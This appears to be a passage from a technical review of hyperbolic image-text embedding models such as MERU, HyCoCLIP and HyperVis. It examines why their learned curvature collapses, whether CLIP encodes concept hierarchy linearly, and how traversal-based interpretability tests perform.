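It is unclear why the contrastive gradient pushes c up in one setting and down in the other, and why the norms shrink. Weight decay, which makes a network's weights slightly smaller at every step, is one possible cause of the shrinking norms. It does not directly cause the fall in c. MERU and HyCoCLIP do not apply it to c, and in PHyCLIP it pulls each curvature towards 1, yet Byrman and colleagues found that all 64 still reached the floor. Weight decay is, however, applied to the encoders, and a quirk in the inherited code also applies it to the scaling factors in their normalisation layers, even though the configuration files appear to exempt them. Either effect could make the output vectors shorter.

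The learned temperature may also contribute, because it can offset a change in the scale of the embeddings. The contrastive loss may therefore do little to prevent norms from shrinking until the temperature reaches its minimum. Curvature can have a similar effect, and Yoshikawa and Matsubara describe PHyCLIP's learned curvatures as weights on the distances in its factors. Kim and colleagues did not vary weight decay or temperature, so they could not separate the effects of these from those of the losses.

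The wide-cone explanation also does not apply to ARGENT, whose loss has no aperture but whose curvature still fell to its lower limit. A version of the shortcut may still apply, because ARGENT penalises the exterior angle. In the example above, lowering c from 1 to 0.1 reduces that angle from 77° to 56° without moving either flat vector. Measuring the gradients from each of ARGENT's losses separately would show whether this effect is large enough to matter.

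Numerical precision also affects how fast curvature falls. MERU computes the exponential map and its losses with 32-bit numbers, although much of the network uses 16-bit numbers. In *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, Shin (2026) used 16-bit numbers for those parts too and compared the runs after 10,000 steps. With 16-bit numbers, the curvature approached its floor at least 2,635 steps later, about the same delay as when the entailment loss was removed, and the images' u was 0.41 instead of 0.25.

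Shin therefore argues that a flat model does not show that hyperbolic geometry is useless, because the arithmetic affects which states training can reach. The experiment only partly supports this. Both versions ended nearly flat, and the one with more accurate arithmetic was flatter. When Shin restarted training from the released MERU weights with less precise distances, c rose above 0.105 for a while but returned to the floor by about step 3,200.

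### Why ranking concepts by depth does not help

An obvious repair is to add a loss that directly requires specific concepts to lie further from the origin than general ones. With r for the length of an encoder's flat output vector and m for the required margin, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{depth}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - (r_{\text{specific}} - r_{\text{general}})\bigr)$$

The model could learn an order from it, but the formula does not contain the curvature parameter c, so its gradient with respect to c is zero. A model could also satisfy it perfectly in flat space.

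A loss could instead rank concepts by their scaled radius, √c · ρ, which depends on c. But a model can then increase the difference between two concepts by increasing both norms. If a general concept has norm 1 and a specific one has norm 1.5, their scaled radii at c = 0.1 differ by 0.16. Doubling both norms doubles the difference to 0.32 without changing c. Kim and colleagues conclude that such a loss needs a separate control on the growth of norms.

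They also checked whether a depth loss could keep c from falling if the norms were held fixed. For HyCoCLIP, they calculated this loss's gradient with respect to c without adding the loss to training. With the base encoder, the entailment gradient was about 300 times larger than the depth gradient. The depth gradient also pushed c down in about a third of the measurements. When a specific concept lies closer to the origin than its general one, raising c increases the error, so the loss pushes c down. A depth loss can therefore support high curvature only if most concepts are already in the right order.

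### HyperVis and a curvature of 4

Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *HyperVis*, where the learned curvature rose from 1 and stabilised at 4.0. HyperVis is an addition to LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images. It compares 36 regions of an image, places the relations between them in hyperbolic space, and passes the four most relevant relations to the language model as extra input. The original vision encoder and language model stay frozen, except for small trainable adapters in the language model.

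HyperVis uses a spatial hierarchy. If at least about 80% of one region lies inside another, the entailment loss places the inner region in the cone of the outer one. This makes the whole more general than the part, the reverse of HyCoCLIP's order. A repulsion loss pushes regions that barely overlap towards directions at least 90° apart.

HyperVis also uses a different cone, with half-aperture

$$\omega = \arcsin\frac{K}{\rho}$$

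MERU's formula has 2K/(√c · ρ) where HyperVis's has K/ρ. For an embedding at distance 1 from the origin, lowering c from 4 to 0.1 widens MERU's cone from 3.2° to 38.5°, but HyperVis's only from 3.2° to 5.6°. HyperVis also measures the angle between two regions at the origin, where it does not depend directly on c. Flattening the space therefore does little to satisfy HyperVis's entailment loss. The model can widen its cones more easily by increasing a learned multiplier, initially 1.5, on the half-aperture.

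At first, the curvature c shared a limit on gradient size with about 13 million other parameters, which made its gradient about 10,000 times smaller and left it near its starting value. Farazi and colleagues then gave c its own optimiser without a limit. They also mention a "hinge" on the curvature in their ablations but do not define it. If the hinge keeps c within a range, it could partly explain why c settles at 4.0.

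The main evidence that curvature helps comes from SugarCrepe, which tests composition. HyperVis scored 79.9%, compared with 75.4% for a flat version of the same system and 73.7% for the original LLaVA-1.5. On GQA, a set of questions about images, the hyperbolic and flat versions were almost equal, at 61.0% and 60.8%. The table shows how the SugarCrepe score varied with curvature and losses.

| Version | Final c | SugarCrepe (%) |
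|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 75.4 |
| Fixed curvature | 0.1 | 76.6 |
| Fixed curvature | 0.5 | 74.3 |
| Fixed curvature | 1 | 79.6 |
| Fixed curvature | 2 | 76.9 |
| Fixed curvature | 3 | 80.1 |
| Learned curvature, both losses | 4.0 | 79.9 |
| Learned curvature, entailment loss only | Not reported | 79.8 |
| Learned curvature, repulsion loss only | 1.72 | 75.9 |
| Learned curvature, neither loss | About 1 | 74.5 |

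The scores do not rise steadily with curvature. A fixed c of 0.1 did better than 0.5 and about as well as 2. Other settings also had large effects. Passing two relations to the language model instead of four raised the score to 82.3%, and passing eight lowered it to 72.8%. With one score per setting, the 4.6-point lead over the flat version is hard to separate from this variation.

The version with only the entailment loss scored almost as well as the full model. In an earlier run that accidentally left out the repulsion loss, c fell to 0.29. If c fell similarly in the entailment-only version, most of the gain does not depend on a curvature of 4.

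Farazi and colleagues attribute the gain to the cones, which they argue become half-spaces in flat space and lose precision. They point out that the entailment loss ended about six times higher in the flat version. But half-spaces are easier to satisfy than narrow cones, so the loss should have been lower.

HyperVis does not report the scaled radius, so it is unclear how strongly curvature affects its embeddings. At c = 4, an embedding needs to be only 0.44 units from the origin to reach u = 1. The code allows flat vectors up to length 5, so embeddings could lie far enough out for curvature to affect them strongly, but a high c does not show that they do. HyperVis shows that c does not collapse under every training objective. However, its cones, losses, optimiser and task all differ from MERU's, so it does not show which change would keep MERU's curvature high.

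### Other ways to hold curvature up

*HyFL-CLIP* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a trained CLIP model for long captions instead of training from scratch. It also trains the model's hyperbolic distances to reproduce CLIP's similarities between images and short captions. The curvature c starts at 1 and ends at 0.9994. The objective may keep c stable, but such a small change could also mean that c received almost no training signal, as in the early version of HyperVis.

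HyFL-CLIP also sets K to 1, ten times MERU's value. If its cones otherwise follow MERU's formula, they reach their maximum width at u = 2, which is 1.44 units from the origin when c = 1. Embeddings closer than that would have fully open cones from the start, so lowering c could not widen them. The curvature could then stay high even though the width of the cones carried no information.

A more direct approach is to control the scaled radius itself. Shin tried this with language models, adjusting the training to keep embeddings in a range where the geometry differed measurably from flat space and the numerical calculations remained valid. In the first version, the typical embedding in each batch stayed in this range for 500 steps with all six random seeds, but embeddings of separate test data did not. They did once Shin rescaled the training targets and fixed the temperature. However, 500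 steps is a short test. When MERU and HyCoCLIP were trained without the entailment loss, they were still moving further into curved space at that point, and their scaled radius began to fall only about a thousand steps later.

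## Hierarchy in standard CLIP and whether it is linear

CLIP's embeddings have hierarchical structure, even though its training objective contains no cones, curvature or term for generality. *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2024) found that general captions tend to lie closer to a suitable root than specific captions do. Nguyen and colleagues found that concepts tend to lie closer to their own descendants than to concepts on other branches. Both studies used flat geometry, and linear methods can recover most of what they measured.

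### The empty caption as a root

CLIP's normalised embeddings are all the same distance from the origin, so the origin cannot serve as a root. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used the embedding of an empty caption instead, because an empty caption could accompany almost any image. Their method, Radial Embeddings, treats distance from this root as a measure of specificity. It measures entailment by the exterior angle at the general text, with the empty caption in place of the origin. The method has no aperture, so it ranks pairs but does not classify them as true or false entailments.

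They expected this to work because the contrastive loss pulls "animal" towards pictures of dogs, zebras and fish, which should leave it somewhere near their center.

To test the idea, Alper and Averbuch-Elor built HierarCaps, which *ARGENT* later used. It has 73,000 training images and 1,000 test images, each with four captions. One image has the captions "animal", "goat", "goat on island" and "a goat eating leaves of a lemon tree on the island". The first step is taxonomic and the later ones add detail, so the dataset mixes both kinds of hierarchy. The language model Llama 2 produced the general captions by shortening real ones, and a second model discarded chains in which a caption did not follow from the next, more detailed one. This left about 900 chains, which Llama 2 used as examples to write 10,000 more. A smaller model trained on those completed the dataset. They corrected the test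 set by hand after finding that 75% of its automatically generated chains were fully valid.

The order score in the table is the Kendall correlation between the correct order of an image's four captions and their distances from the root. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 on average for a random one. Recall is the share of the four correct captions that the model retrieves during traversal, and precision is the share of retrieved captions that are correct. HyperLex is a set of word pairs rated by the degree to which one word is a type of the other, and the table gives the correlation between these ratings and the exterior angle.

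| Model | Order score | Recall | Precision | HyperLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| CLIP, base, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| OpenCLIP, huge | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| OpenCLIP, huge, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| MERU, large | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | Not reported |

CLIP's order score of 0.89 means that about 5.5% of caption pairs are in the wrong order, and MERU's 0.79 means about 10.5%. CLIP therefore does better than a model designed for hierarchy, even though CLIP had no hierarchical training and Alper and Averbuch-Elor tested MERU with its own hyperbolic procedure. But this is weak evidence about geometry, because CLIP had over 30 times as much training data and MERU is much worse at matching images and texts in general. A fairer comparison would be with the CLIP model that Desai and colleagues trained on MERU's data.

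Fine-tuning changed only the text encoder and took a single pass through the HierarCaps captions. Each step compared a general caption e with a true specific caption e′ and a contradictory one e″ (for example "animal", "goat" and "portrait"), using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RE}} = \Xi(e, e') - \Xi(e, e'')$$

where Ξ is the exterior angle. A second term kept the text embeddings close to their original positions. When Alper and Averbuch-Elor used an entailment-cone loss instead, recall fell to 0.30, below the 0.36 of CLIP without fine-tuning.

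### How much of the order is text length

More specific captions in HierarCaps are usually longer, so a model could order them by length. One ablation suggests that this affects the scores. A text encoder trained from random weights with the same loss reached an order score of 0.93, above pretrained CLIP's 0.89, although it could not match texts with images and its HyperLex correlation was only 0.11. A model can therefore get a high order score with very little knowledge of what the words mean.

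Alper and Averbuch-Elor checked for this by limiting the test to images whose two most general captions have the same number of words, and then to images whose two most specific captions differ in length by at most four words. No score on HierarCaps changed by more than 0.015. However, they ran these checks only on the fine-tuned model, and neither check controlled for the length of the other captions.

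HyperLex is better evidence because it consists of single words. On its nouns, the base CLIP model reached a correlation of 0.48 without fine-tuning, close to the 0.51 of Poincaré embeddings, which are trained to represent hierarchy. But the huge OpenCLIP model, a public reimplementation of CLIP, had a correlation close to zero before fine-tuning, even though it is far better than base CLIP at retrieval.

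The choice of root matters little, provided the root is not the origin. Fine-tuning with the average text embedding as a fixed root gave an order score of 0.98 and a HyperLex correlation of 0.50, almost the same as with the empty caption. With the origin as the root, the HyperLex correlation dropped to 0.23, and accuracy at naming both the broad and the narrow category of a photograph, such as "stringed instrument" and "banjo", fell from 24% to 4%.

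### Concepts and their branches

Nguyen and colleagues tested a different property, hierarchical angular separation. It holds if every concept u is more similar to each of its descendants v than to any off-branch concept w:

$$\cos(h_u, h_v) > \cos(h_u, h_w)$$

Here h is a concept's embedding, and the off-branch concepts are those neither above nor below u in the hierarchy. "Dog" should be more similar to "labrador" than to "cat" or "truck". The violation rate for "dog" is the share of off-branch concepts that are at least as similar to it as its least similar descendant. To limit the effect of outliers, Nguyen and colleagues rank the descendants from most to least similar and set the threshold at the 95th percentile instead of the last one.

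Nguyen and colleagues used the photographs in ImageNet and the part of WordNet above its categories. The image embedding for "dog" is an average over photographs of all the breeds below it. The averages for "dog" and "labrador" therefore share photographs and would be similar even if the embeddings were meaningless. Measured this way, random vectors had a violation rate of only 1.2%, lower than CLIP's. To correct for this, they split the photographs into two halves and compared averages from one half with those from the other, which raised the rate for random vectors to 76%. The table shows the results with this correction. The shuffle control reassigns the ImageNet categories at random within the same tree.

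| Image representation | Violation rate (%) | After shuffling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| Untrained CLIP encoder | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| Pretrained CLIP encoder | 2.95 | 32.9 |
| Random vectors | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Raw pixels already have about half as many violations as their shuffle control, and passing them through an untrained network changes little. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why, but part of the reason could be that related objects often share colours and backgrounds. Training cuts the violation rate to less than a tenth of the control's. The pattern also holds for a separate taxonomy of birds, where the violation rate was 3.8% for pretrained CLIP and 41.2% for the control.

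In an untrained text encoder, by contrast, the violation rate is high throughout the tree, because related words such as "labrador" and "dog" are not spelled alike. The rate becomes low only with training.

This property groups concepts into branches but does not order them, because cosine similarity is symmetric. Ordering them requires something like the distance from a root.

### How training passes the hierarchy to texts

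Nguyen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of how texts acquire this structure. Their model freezes the image embeddings and treats the embedding of each text concept as a free vector, with no encoder behind it. The caption of a labrador photograph may be "labrador", "dog" or "animal". For a simplified contrastive loss without the softmax, they solve for the best text embedding exactly. Apart from sampling noise, it is proportional to

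$$\mu_k - \xi_k\,\mu_{\text{root}}$$

where μₖ is the average of the images below concept k, μ_root is the average of all images, and ξₖ is larger for rarer captions. Because "dog" is a caption for labradors and corgis alike, the loss pulls its embedding towards their average. The push from mismatched images adds the second term.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the images of four breeds have length one and point in the directions below. The table gives the resulting text directions for ξ = 0.5, about the lowest value in ImageNet.

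| | Labrador | Dog | Corgi | Siamese | Cat | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 20° | 30° | 40° | 100° | 110° | 120° |
| Texts | −1° | 11° | 24° | 116° | 129° | 141° |

"Dog" stays between its two breeds, and the angle between "dog" and "cat" widens from 80° to 118°. Subtracting the average of all images also keeps texts away from the centre of the images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is another cause of the modality gap.

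Under the theorem, the texts' violation rate at each concept is at most the share of off-branch images that violate the condition or come within a certain margin of doing so. The margin grows with the noise in the images and the size of the subtracted term. A similar result holds for CLIP's actual loss, but only if a strong enough penalty on the length of the text embeddings replaces CLIP's normalisation.

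The theorem gives no guarantee for real CLIP images because its condition fails, and the margin it would give is larger than 2, the greatest possible difference between two cosines. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed the best text embeddings directly for the simplified loss. With the images from OpenAI's CLIP, the texts had a violation rate of 9.6%, about three times that of the images. When they shuffled the general captions among the images, the rate rose to 54%. The mechanism therefore transfers much of the structure but adds some errors, and it depends on general captions appearing with the right images.

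They also trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch on ImageNet with artificial captions. From the first epoch on, the violation rate for texts was lowest when each caption named either the image's category or one of that category's ancestors. It fell less when captions named only the category, and it stayed high when general captions were shuffled. Web captions are much less orderly, and many concepts rarely appear in them. In the theoretical model, all concepts that never appear in a caption get the same embedding, although a real text encoder could do better by generalising from related words.

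### What a nonlinear hierarchy would mean

The claim that CLIP encodes hierarchy nonlinearly could mean several things. A nonlinear probe might predict a concept's depth in WordNet where a linear probe fails. The relation between two concepts might require a nonlinear function of both embeddings. Or the distances between embeddings might fit a curved space better than a flat one. Only the first would show that hierarchy is not linearly accessible in CLIP, because a relation can be nonlinear even if each concept's own properties are linear, and points in a flat space with enough dimensions can have distances that look curved.

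Hierarchical angular separation tests linear probes. As in zero-shot classification, the embedding of "dog" acts as the weight vector of a linear probe, which here separates descendants of "dog" from off-branch concepts. CLIP's low violation rate means that these probes work well without training, at least for averages of many images.

### Distance from a root is linear

The distance that Alper and Averbuch-Elor use to measure generality is also a linear measurement. For an embedding e and a fixed root r,

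$$\lVert e-r\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,e\cdot r = 2 - 2\,e\cdot r$$

because both vectors have length one. Ranking concepts by their distance from the root is the same as ranking them by their dot product with r, which is what a linear probe with weight vector r computes. If the root has some other length, only the constant changes. The success of this measure therefore cannot be evidence for a nonlinear code. The argument does require normalised embeddings, since ‖e‖² is not linear, and a single root for all concepts.

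Alper and Averbuch-Elor trained something close to such a probe by learning only the position of the root and keeping every other embedding fixed. This raised base CLIP's order score from 0.89 to 0.93 and its HyperLex correlation from 0.44 to 0.47. Fine-tuning the whole text encoder raised them to 0.99 and 0.51, so learning a better direction gave part of that gain.

Normalisation helps to explain how a single direction can rank a concept above its own instances. Suppose that "dog" is the average of "labrador" and "corgi", that the two breeds are 60° apart, and that each has a dot product of 0.8 with the root. The average also has a dot product of 0.8, so a linear probe would rate it no more general than the breeds. But its length is only 0.87, and rescaling it to length one raises the dot product to 0.92 and lowers the squared distance from the root from 0.40 to 0.15. Rescaling does not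 always place the average above both breeds. If their dot products were 0.9 and 0.6, the rescaled average would have a dot product of 0.87 and rank below the first breed.

### The exterior angle is not

The exterior angle between a general embedding e and a specific embedding e′ is a nonlinear function of the pair. For vectors of length one, it depends on three dot products:

$$\cos\Xi(e,e') = \frac{e\cdot e' - 1 + e\cdot r - e'\cdot r}{2\sqrt{(1-e\cdot r)(1-e\cdot e')}}$$

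Two of the three dot products, e · r and e′ · r, are the linear generality scores of the two concepts. The third, e · e′, is their cosine similarity. If "dog" has a dot product of 0.8 with the root, "labrador" has 0.5, and their similarity is 0.75, the exterior angle is 84° from "dog" to "labrador" and 141° in the other direction. The asymmetry comes from the difference between the two linear scores and from the square root, which includes the first concept's score but not the second's. The formula is nonlinear, but it uses only each concept's position along one direction and the similarity between the two concepts.

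*Talk in Pieces, See in Whole* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to object detection and argues that distance from the root distorts the exterior angle. It rescales every embedding to the same distance from the root. The exterior angle between two texts is then the same whichever one is treated as more general, so the angle alone no longer shows which one is.

If a nonlinear probe beats a linear one at predicting entailment between pairs, that is not evidence about how CLIP encodes hierarchy, because a linear probe cannot do this task whatever the embeddings look like. A linear probe on two concatenated embeddings scores each one separately and adds the scores. For example, dog–labrador and cat–Siamese are true pairs, while dog–Siamese and cat–labrador are false. The two true pairs have the same total score as the two false pairs, because both totals add up the same four numbers.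 The probe therefore cannot place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

### Measuring whether distances are tree-like

Gromov's δ-hyperbolicity measures how closely a set of distances resembles those in a tree. It starts from the Gromov product of two points x and y, as seen from a third point w:

$$(x,y)_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d(x,w) + d(y,w) - d(x,y)\bigr)$$

In a tree, this is how far the paths from w to x and from w to y run together before they part. If x and y share the first three edges and y and z share the first five, x and z must share at least three. The general condition allows an error of δ:

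$$(x,z)_w \ge \min\bigl((x,y)_w,\,(y,z)_w\bigr) - \delta$$

A dataset's δ is the smallest value that works for all its points, and it is zero for a tree. In *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019) divided δ by half the largest distance in the data to get a relative value between 0 and 1. Features from three image classifiers on four datasets gave values between 0.17 and 0.26. For comparison, points sampled from a two-dimensional hyperbolic disk gave 0.18 and points from an ordinary sphere gave 0.97. They concluded that image data is strongly hyperbolic.

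The networks they tested are older than CLIP and learned from labels instead of captions, so the values may not apply to CLIP. A more basic problem is that δ can be near zero without a hierarchy. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (2024) shows that δ also approaches zero for random points from a Gaussian distribution in flat space as the number of dimensions grows. Random points in high dimensions are all about equally far apart, and in 512 dimensions their distances typically vary by only about 3%. If all distances were exactly equal, every Gromov product of different points would be the same and δ would be zero. The matching tree would be a star, in which every point connects directly to a common centre, with no levels in between.

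A low δ can therefore reflect many dimensions rather than a hierarchy. The comparison surfaces in the 2019 study were two-dimensional, while image-network features typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A better control would be random points in flat space with the same number of dimensions and the same spread along each, or the shuffled taxonomy that Nguyen and colleagues used. Khrulkov and colleagues also proposed a formula for choosing a model's curvature from δ. It gave c = 0.33 for their data, but they found that a much flatter 0.05 sometimes worked better.

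### Directions for parents and children

In the linear view, the directions for different concepts can be related. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Park and colleagues found that parent and child concepts in language models tend to occupy perpendicular subspaces, while concepts at the same level may overlap. The embedding of "labrador" could then be the embedding of "dog" plus a perpendicular vector that separates labradors from other dogs.

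Nguyen and colleagues describe a complete tree of this kind in flat space. Each child is its parent plus a step perpendicular to the parent and all its ancestors, and each parent's steps to its children are evenly spread. Every concept then has the same dot product with the root, but deeper concepts have longer vectors. The cosine with the root therefore falls at every step down the tree, so a linear probe on the normalised vectors can rank each concept above all its descendants. They prove that the tree also satisfies hierarchical angular separation if the angle between parent and child shrinks at least fourfold from one level to the next.

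The construction can fit a tree 15 levels deep with ten children per node into only 24 dimensions, but its angles shrink at least fourfold with each level. If the first step is 60°, the fifth is at most 0.23°, which leaves little room for noise. A fourfold reduction is sufficient but may not be necessary. This need for precision in flat space resembles the precision problem of hyperbolic embeddings. The construction shows that a linear hierarchy is possible in a space much smaller than CLIP's, but not that CLIP contains one in this form.

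### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Another way to look for linear structure is to rebuild CLIP's embeddings from a list of directions. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) writes each image embedding as a non-negative weighted sum of concepts drawn from 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases. Sparse autoencoders learn the directions from data instead.

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained a nested sparse autoencoder. During training, it rebuilds each embedding several times, first from a few of the most active directions and then from progressively more. One model with 6,144 directions explained 99.3% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings. A linear classifier gave the rebuilt embedding the same label as the original 98.7% of the time.

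This is weaker evidence for linear concepts than it appears. More than 1,000 directions, about 17% of the total, were active for a typical image, and the embeddings have only 768 dimensions. Any 768-dimensional vector can be rebuilt from 768 independent directions, whatever it encodes. A standard autoencoder trained to use 64 directions at a time left 17% of the variance unexplained. Zaigrajew and colleagues matched more than 120 directions to named concepts, such as "smile", and showed that strengthening "germany" in a photograph of a police vehicle changed its neighbours from Irish to German vehicles. But "hierarchical" in the title refers to the nested reconstruction, which they tested by measuring how it improves as more directions are added. This does not show that the first directions represent general concepts such as "animal" and the later ones specific concepts such as "labrador".

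*From Flat to Hierarchical* comes closer to providing evidence for a nonlinear code. It argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders, which calculate the strength of every direction in one step, cannot capture concepts whose parents and children are perpendicular but whose siblings overlap. The alternative, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that finds the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains.

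For example, let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), "labrador" (0, 1, 0) and "corgi" (0, 0.8, 0.6). An image of a labrador might have the embedding (1, 0.5, 0), which is "animal" plus half of "labrador". Its dot products with the three directions are 1, 0.5 and 0.4, so "corgi" looks almost as active as "labrador". Matching pursuit first removes "animal", leaving (0, 0.5, 0), and then removes "labrador", leaving the zero vector, so "corgi" gets a coefficient of zero. The procedure is nonlinear because the remainder at each step depends on the earlier choices.

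MP-SAE recovered the relations within and between levels of synthetic trees better than existing autoencoders did. *From Flat to Hierarchical* also reports features in CLIP that are shared by images and texts and that linear encoders had missed. It concludes that some useful features are not linearly accessible.

That conclusion challenges only linear accessibility, which concerns how features are read from an embedding. MP-SAE still assumes linear representation, in the sense of Garg and colleagues, because it rebuilds each embedding as a weighted sum of directions. Beating another autoencoder also does not show that every linear probe would fail. In the example, a probe with weights (0, 1, −4/3) gives 1 for "labrador" and 0 for both "animal" and "corgi", so a linear probe trained on labels could separate the breeds perfectly. Showing that the code is nonlinear would require MP-SAE's features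 to predict something about the hierarchy that the best linear probe on the same embeddings cannot.

### The missing comparisons

None of the studies discussed here identifies a nonlinear code for hierarchy in CLIP. The most direct test would be to train a linear probe and a small nonlinear network to predict a concept's depth in WordNet from its CLIP embedding. The test would have to hold out whole branches, such as all birds, because a flexible network could otherwise memorise which regions of the embedding space contain deep concepts. It would also need a shuffled taxonomy as a control. If the nonlinear network clearly outperformed the linear probe on the held-out branches, that would be evidence that CLIP encodes depth in a form that linear probes miss.

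A curved adapter, a small trainable layer that maps frozen CLIP embeddings into hyperbolic space, would be a less direct test. The exponential map alone would not change how pairs are ranked, because it leaves all of CLIP's embeddings at the same distance from the origin, where hyperbolic distance gives the same ranking as cosine similarity. The adapter would have to learn new lengths for the embeddings, and any hierarchical order it then produced could come from the learned layer and its training labels. Only a comparison with a flat adapter of the same size, trained on the same labels, could show that the curvature helped. HyFL-CLIP, the hyperbolic model for long captions, does not settle the question because it fine-tunes CLIP instead of keeping the embeddings frozen.

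## What radius, paths and cones tell an interpreter

Hyperbolic models should be easier to interpret than CLIP. An embedding's radius should show how general its concept is, the path from an image to the root should pass through increasingly general descriptions, and a concept's cone should contain its instances. A nearly flat model could also have these properties, because a radial order does not need curvature. These claims need evidence that the order exists and does not come from something simpler, such as caption length. It also matters whether a flat model would give an interpreter the same information.

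### Traversals in MERU and CLIP

Desai and colleagues used traversals to reveal the hierarchy in MERU. They placed 50 equally spaced points on the shortest path from an image to the root and retrieved the text nearest to each point. The root is the origin in MERU and the normalised average of all RedCaps image and text embeddings in CLIP. The table shows the results for four of their photographs, with candidate texts from a stock photo site.

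| Photograph | MERU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | full caption → bengal → cat → domestic | full caption |
| Horse | white horse → equine → equestrian → beauty → female → fluffy | white horse |
| Camera | retro photo camera on table → fujinomiya → vintage → style | nothing |
| Bridge | brooklyn bridge → new york city → city → outdoors → day | full caption → new york city → new york |

MERU retrieves more texts, and some of its steps generalise, such as the one from "bengal" to "cat". Other steps do not, such as those to "Fujinomiya", which is a Japanese city, and to "female" and "fluffy", which are not broader categories for a white horse.

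The lists also depend on how retrieval works near the origin. A path in MERU keeps the image's direction and only reduces its radius. In nearly flat space, the squared distance between a point at radius s on the path and a caption with norm ρ is

$$s^2 + \rho^2 - 2s\rho\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the caption and the image. The first term is the same for every caption. Near the image, the last term favours captions that point in the same direction. As s approaches zero, that term vanishes and the caption with the smallest norm wins, whatever its meaning.

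Records that Kim and colleagues published for the base-size MERU fit this formula. For a photograph of a calf with its mother, one retrieved caption describes a cow being milked and has a norm of 0.488 and a cosine of 0.727 with the image. The next caption is "I do not know what this is supposed to be", with a norm of 0.384 and a cosine of 0.682. If the image has the model's average norm of 0.83, the second caption should replace the first about 41% of the way to the root. The change occurred between steps 8 and 9 of 20. The second caption is also the last on the path for a photograph of a desk with several monitors.

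That caption is vague enough to pass for a general concept, but the caption with the smallest norm is not always general. In HyCoCLIP, the caption with the smallest norm among 25,014 COCO captions describes a living room with modern furniture. Every path that reaches the origin, including the calf's, ends at this living room caption.

### Repeating the traversals with a flat model

Chou and Alam repeated the traversals with the same 60 photographs and candidate texts, using their own CLIP, MERU and flat EuCLIP models. They also tried keeping only captions whose entailment cone contained the current point on the path, for several values of the cone constant K. The table shows the average number of different texts per photograph, not counting the root.

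| Model, base size | Training data | Without filter | With cone filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DataComp | 1.82 | Not applicable |
| EuCLIP | DataComp | 2.25 | 3.78 (K = 0.8) |
| MERU | DataComp | 1.78 | 1.70 (K = 0.1) |
| MERU, as released | RedCaps | 3.38 | 3.62 (K = 0.1) |

MERU's advantage over CLIP disappeared when both models were trained on DataComp. Chou and Alam think this is most likely because RedCaps captions sometimes began with the name of the Reddit forum, which may especially help a model designed for hierarchy. They could not check the released base-size CLIP because its files did not include a root.

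Filtering with the cones added little. In the MERU model trained on DataComp, it barely changed the results for any K from 0.1 to 0.8. In EuCLIP, it removed every caption when K was between 0.3 and 0.7, even though the model was trained with K = 0.3. Only the wider cones at K = 0.8 produced longer lists, which are not necessarily better hierarchies. One EuCLIP path ran from "photo camera" through "pets" and "domestic dog" to "national park".

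Desai and colleagues also described MERU's texts and images as two concentric rings around the root, with the texts closer in. Chou and Alam found that this separation appears only with the entailment loss, in both flat and hyperbolic models. They also found that the rings are not centred on the origin. In the smaller EuCLIP model, the loss increased the distance between the average embedding and the origin from 0.30 to 1.24 units.

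### A preregistered test against WordNet

Counting captions does not show whether they are in the right order. Another check is whether the norms of the retrieved captions fall at every step, but Kim and colleagues found that this measure cannot detect a hierarchy. Even when they assigned norms that matched specificity almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.974), only 20.5% of the steps showed a fall, which is within the range of 18.7% to 22.8% for random norms.

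They therefore designed a new test and fixed its thresholds before running it on four released and retrained models. Each path starts at the text embedding of one of 200 ImageNet classes and moves towards the origin in 20 steps, excluding the origin. The correct answer is the class's chain of ancestors in WordNet. The candidates are only the class's own ancestors in the easier version, and all the unambiguous ImageNet classes and their ancestors in the harder one.

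Coverage is the share of ancestors that the path retrieves in order, and progress is how far up the chain it gets. The last column shows the share of paths that retrieve a wrong concept outside their own branch, at the step where this happened most often.

| Model | Own ancestors: coverage | Own ancestors: progress | All concepts: coverage | All concepts: progress | Drawn to a wrong concept (%) |
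|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU, small | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 99.0 |
| MERU, base | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 99.0 |
| HyCoCLIP, base | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 93.5 |
| PHyCLIP, base | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 86.5 |

The lower threshold was 0.12 for both measures, about one step in an average chain. The upper threshold, marking a hierarchy good enough to use, was 0.50 and included a separate measure of order. When the candidates were only each concept's own ancestors, all four models passed the lower threshold and none passed the upper one. When the candidates were all concepts, only the small MERU passed the lower threshold.

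The models therefore contain some order within the correct branch, but an interpreter would need to know the branch in advance. Even then, MERU's paths retrieve only about two ancestors out of eight. They still do better than HyCoCLIP's and PHyCLIP's, so training on regions and phrases did not improve this kind of order. The test did not include a flat model, so it cannot show whether the order depends on hyperbolic training.

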